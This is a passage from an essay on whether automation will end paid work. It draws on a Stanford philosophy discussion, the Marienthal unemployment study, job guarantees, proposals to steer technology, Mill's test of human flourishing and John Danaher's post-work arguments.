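Money alone would not have settled Taylor's worries. At Bradley he also asked how people would find meaning in "a world without cognitive labor".

Taylor had seemed untroubled by this at the start of the 2017 show, when he was playing the optimist. He said Stanford could "take this job and shove it" if he had what he needed, because he would rather paint, play music and write philosophy. But when Bidadanure said many jobs were dull and mechanical, he talked about his father.

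Taylor's father grew up as a poor sharecropper under segregation, left home at 14, joined the army and then found a factory job. The work was back-breaking, but Taylor said it gave his father's life dignity and purpose. His father raised four children, who all went to college, and Taylor called him one of the most optimistic people he had ever met.

Bidadanure distinguished between work and jobs. Work, for her, means putting sustained effort and attention into a task, and a job is one way of doing it, usually for pay. If every job disappeared, people would still have children to raise, ageing parents to look after and neighbours to help. She thought such activities could also provide what is good about work, including skill, community and the chance to contribute. Satz thought she was too hard on jobs. Even work that looks unskilled takes planning and thought, Satz said, and it brings together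 people who would otherwise never meet.

Taylor liked the distinction, but his own life's work was philosophy, and although he had pursued it through several jobs, he couldn't have done it without a job that paid him for it. A basic income might solve that problem for a philosopher, who mainly needs time and books. It would do less for a surgeon, who needs a hospital and patients who want a human to operate. It might not have helped Taylor's father much either, because part of the point of his factory job was that his children depended on it, and a cheque that arrived whether he worked or not would have taken that away.

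Some old evidence suggests that people with free time don't easily take up painting and philosophy. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the Austrian village of Marienthal, where the textile factory had closed and put most families out of work. The villagers had all day to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before. They also took less part in politics, which casts some doubt on Taylor's hope that people without jobs would use their time to keep the rich in check. But the villagers were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

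### Good jobs for all

Satz asked why the central demand shouldn't be a good job for everyone. Bidadanure didn't object to good jobs, but she was suspicious of job guarantees because people who refuse the job on offer often lose their benefits.

A guarantee doesn't have to work that way. In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to everyone in the Marienthal area who had been out of work for a year or more, and people were free to refuse. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that the programme raised participants' incomes, gave their days more structure and made them feel more included.

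It is harder to see how a guarantee would work if machines could do nearly everything better. Taylor's father made things that people wanted. He might have felt differently about carrying parts across a factory beside an idle conveyor belt, with the government paying his wages to keep him busy. A guarantee makes more sense for work where human contact is part of the service. Satz gave the example of Meals on Wheels, a charity that brings food to people at home. A drone could deliver the meal more cheaply, but many customers also want the visit.

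### Steering technology

Satz also argued that technology "is not a force of nature". Companies now aim much of their innovation at saving labour, but she said the state could direct more of it towards health, ageing and the environment, which might need plenty of workers. Taylor agreed that this could happen but doubted that it would in an economy with so little regulation, and he asked her what she expected to happen.

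The economist Daron Acemoglu has since become the best-known advocate of steering. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that new technology has made most people richer only when it gave workers useful things to do and workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains. Acemoglu also blames the tax system. In 2020 he, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%.

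This gap can lead a firm to buy a machine that is worse value than a worker. Suppose a worker would do a job for $50,000 after tax. With a 25% tax, hiring her costs about $67,000. A machine that costs $60,000 before a 5% tax comes to about $63,000, so the firm buys the machine, even though the worker would cost $10,000 less without the taxes.

Developers can also choose what to build. The Stanford Humanities Center's *Rob Reich on Artificial Intelligence* describes a talk in which Reich, a Stanford political theorist, distinguishes machines that do tasks for us from machines that do tasks with us. He argues that developers, governments and users will together decide how AI affects labour.

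The same program can both help workers and replace them. Taylor said at Bradley that some radiologists saw AI as another tool, which would be "a win-win", but he asked whether anyone could guarantee that it would stay that way. A program that marks suspicious spots on a scan helps the radiologist as long as she has to check its work. Once it is accurate enough, the hospital can stop asking her to check. Steering can probably delay job losses, but it is unlikely to protect a job permanently if AI keeps improving. Taxing workers and machines more equally looks like the safest part of the proposal, because officials would not have to guess which inventions will help workers.

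### Does it enhance human life?

Each of these remedies needs a purpose, and in his 2019 post Taylor found one in *On Liberty* (1859) by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and even say prayers. He thought that replacing even the stunted people of his own day with such machines would be a considerable loss. He wrote that human nature is "a tree, which requires to grow and develop itself on all sides".

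Mill was mainly warning against conformity. He thought that people who followed custom instead of choosing how to live were behaving like machines, and he used the automatons to show that what people become matters as well as what they produce. Taylor turned the passage into a test for AI. He wrote that the only question worth asking about an AI that might supplant us is whether using it enhances or diminishes human life and the human being.

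The test doesn't always favour keeping jobs. Mill complained about treating a person as a machine "set to do exactly the work prescribed for it", which fairly describes many factory jobs. A washing machine, Bidadanure's example of welcome automation, passes easily, while the drone that replaces a lonely person's only visitor probably fails. The test is harder to apply when one person's life gets better and another's gets worse, as when software makes legal advice cheap and puts young lawyers out of work. Taylor's test includes no rule for weighing one against the other, or for choosing who should decide.

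The philosopher John Danaher believes that work may soon become optional and that this would be "a very good thing", according to Preposterous Universe's *John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia*. He argues that modern work is bad for many people and that automation will make it worse for those who still have to do it. His *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* even draws a lesson from the hikikomori, people in Japan who withdraw from society, often into a single room. He doesn't want to trivialise what many regard as a serious mental health condition, but he thinks withdrawing from economic life could be a path to flourishing.

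Danaher suggests that people could fill such a life with games, broadly defined as any activity in which people take on unnecessary obstacles. Millions of people still enjoy getting better at chess, for example, even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. Games can offer skill, effort and company, which are most of the goods that Bidadanure found in work, but they can't so easily offer what Taylor's father had, which was work that other people needed.

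Danaher himself takes part of this worry seriously. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), he accepts that the technology that ends paid work may spread beyond the workplace. If machines also make the scientific discoveries and solve the moral and political problems, people will have fewer ways to do anything that matters outside their own lives. He proposes that people integrate more closely with technology, so that they take part in what it achieves rather than merely watch.

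He also sets aside how society would distribute the gains from automation, so his case assumes that someone has already solved the problem Taylor began with. Retired people on good pensions come fairly close to the life he describes, and many of them enjoy it. But they have a secure income, and most can look back on years when other people relied on their work. A 20-year-old who had never been able to find a job would start with neither.
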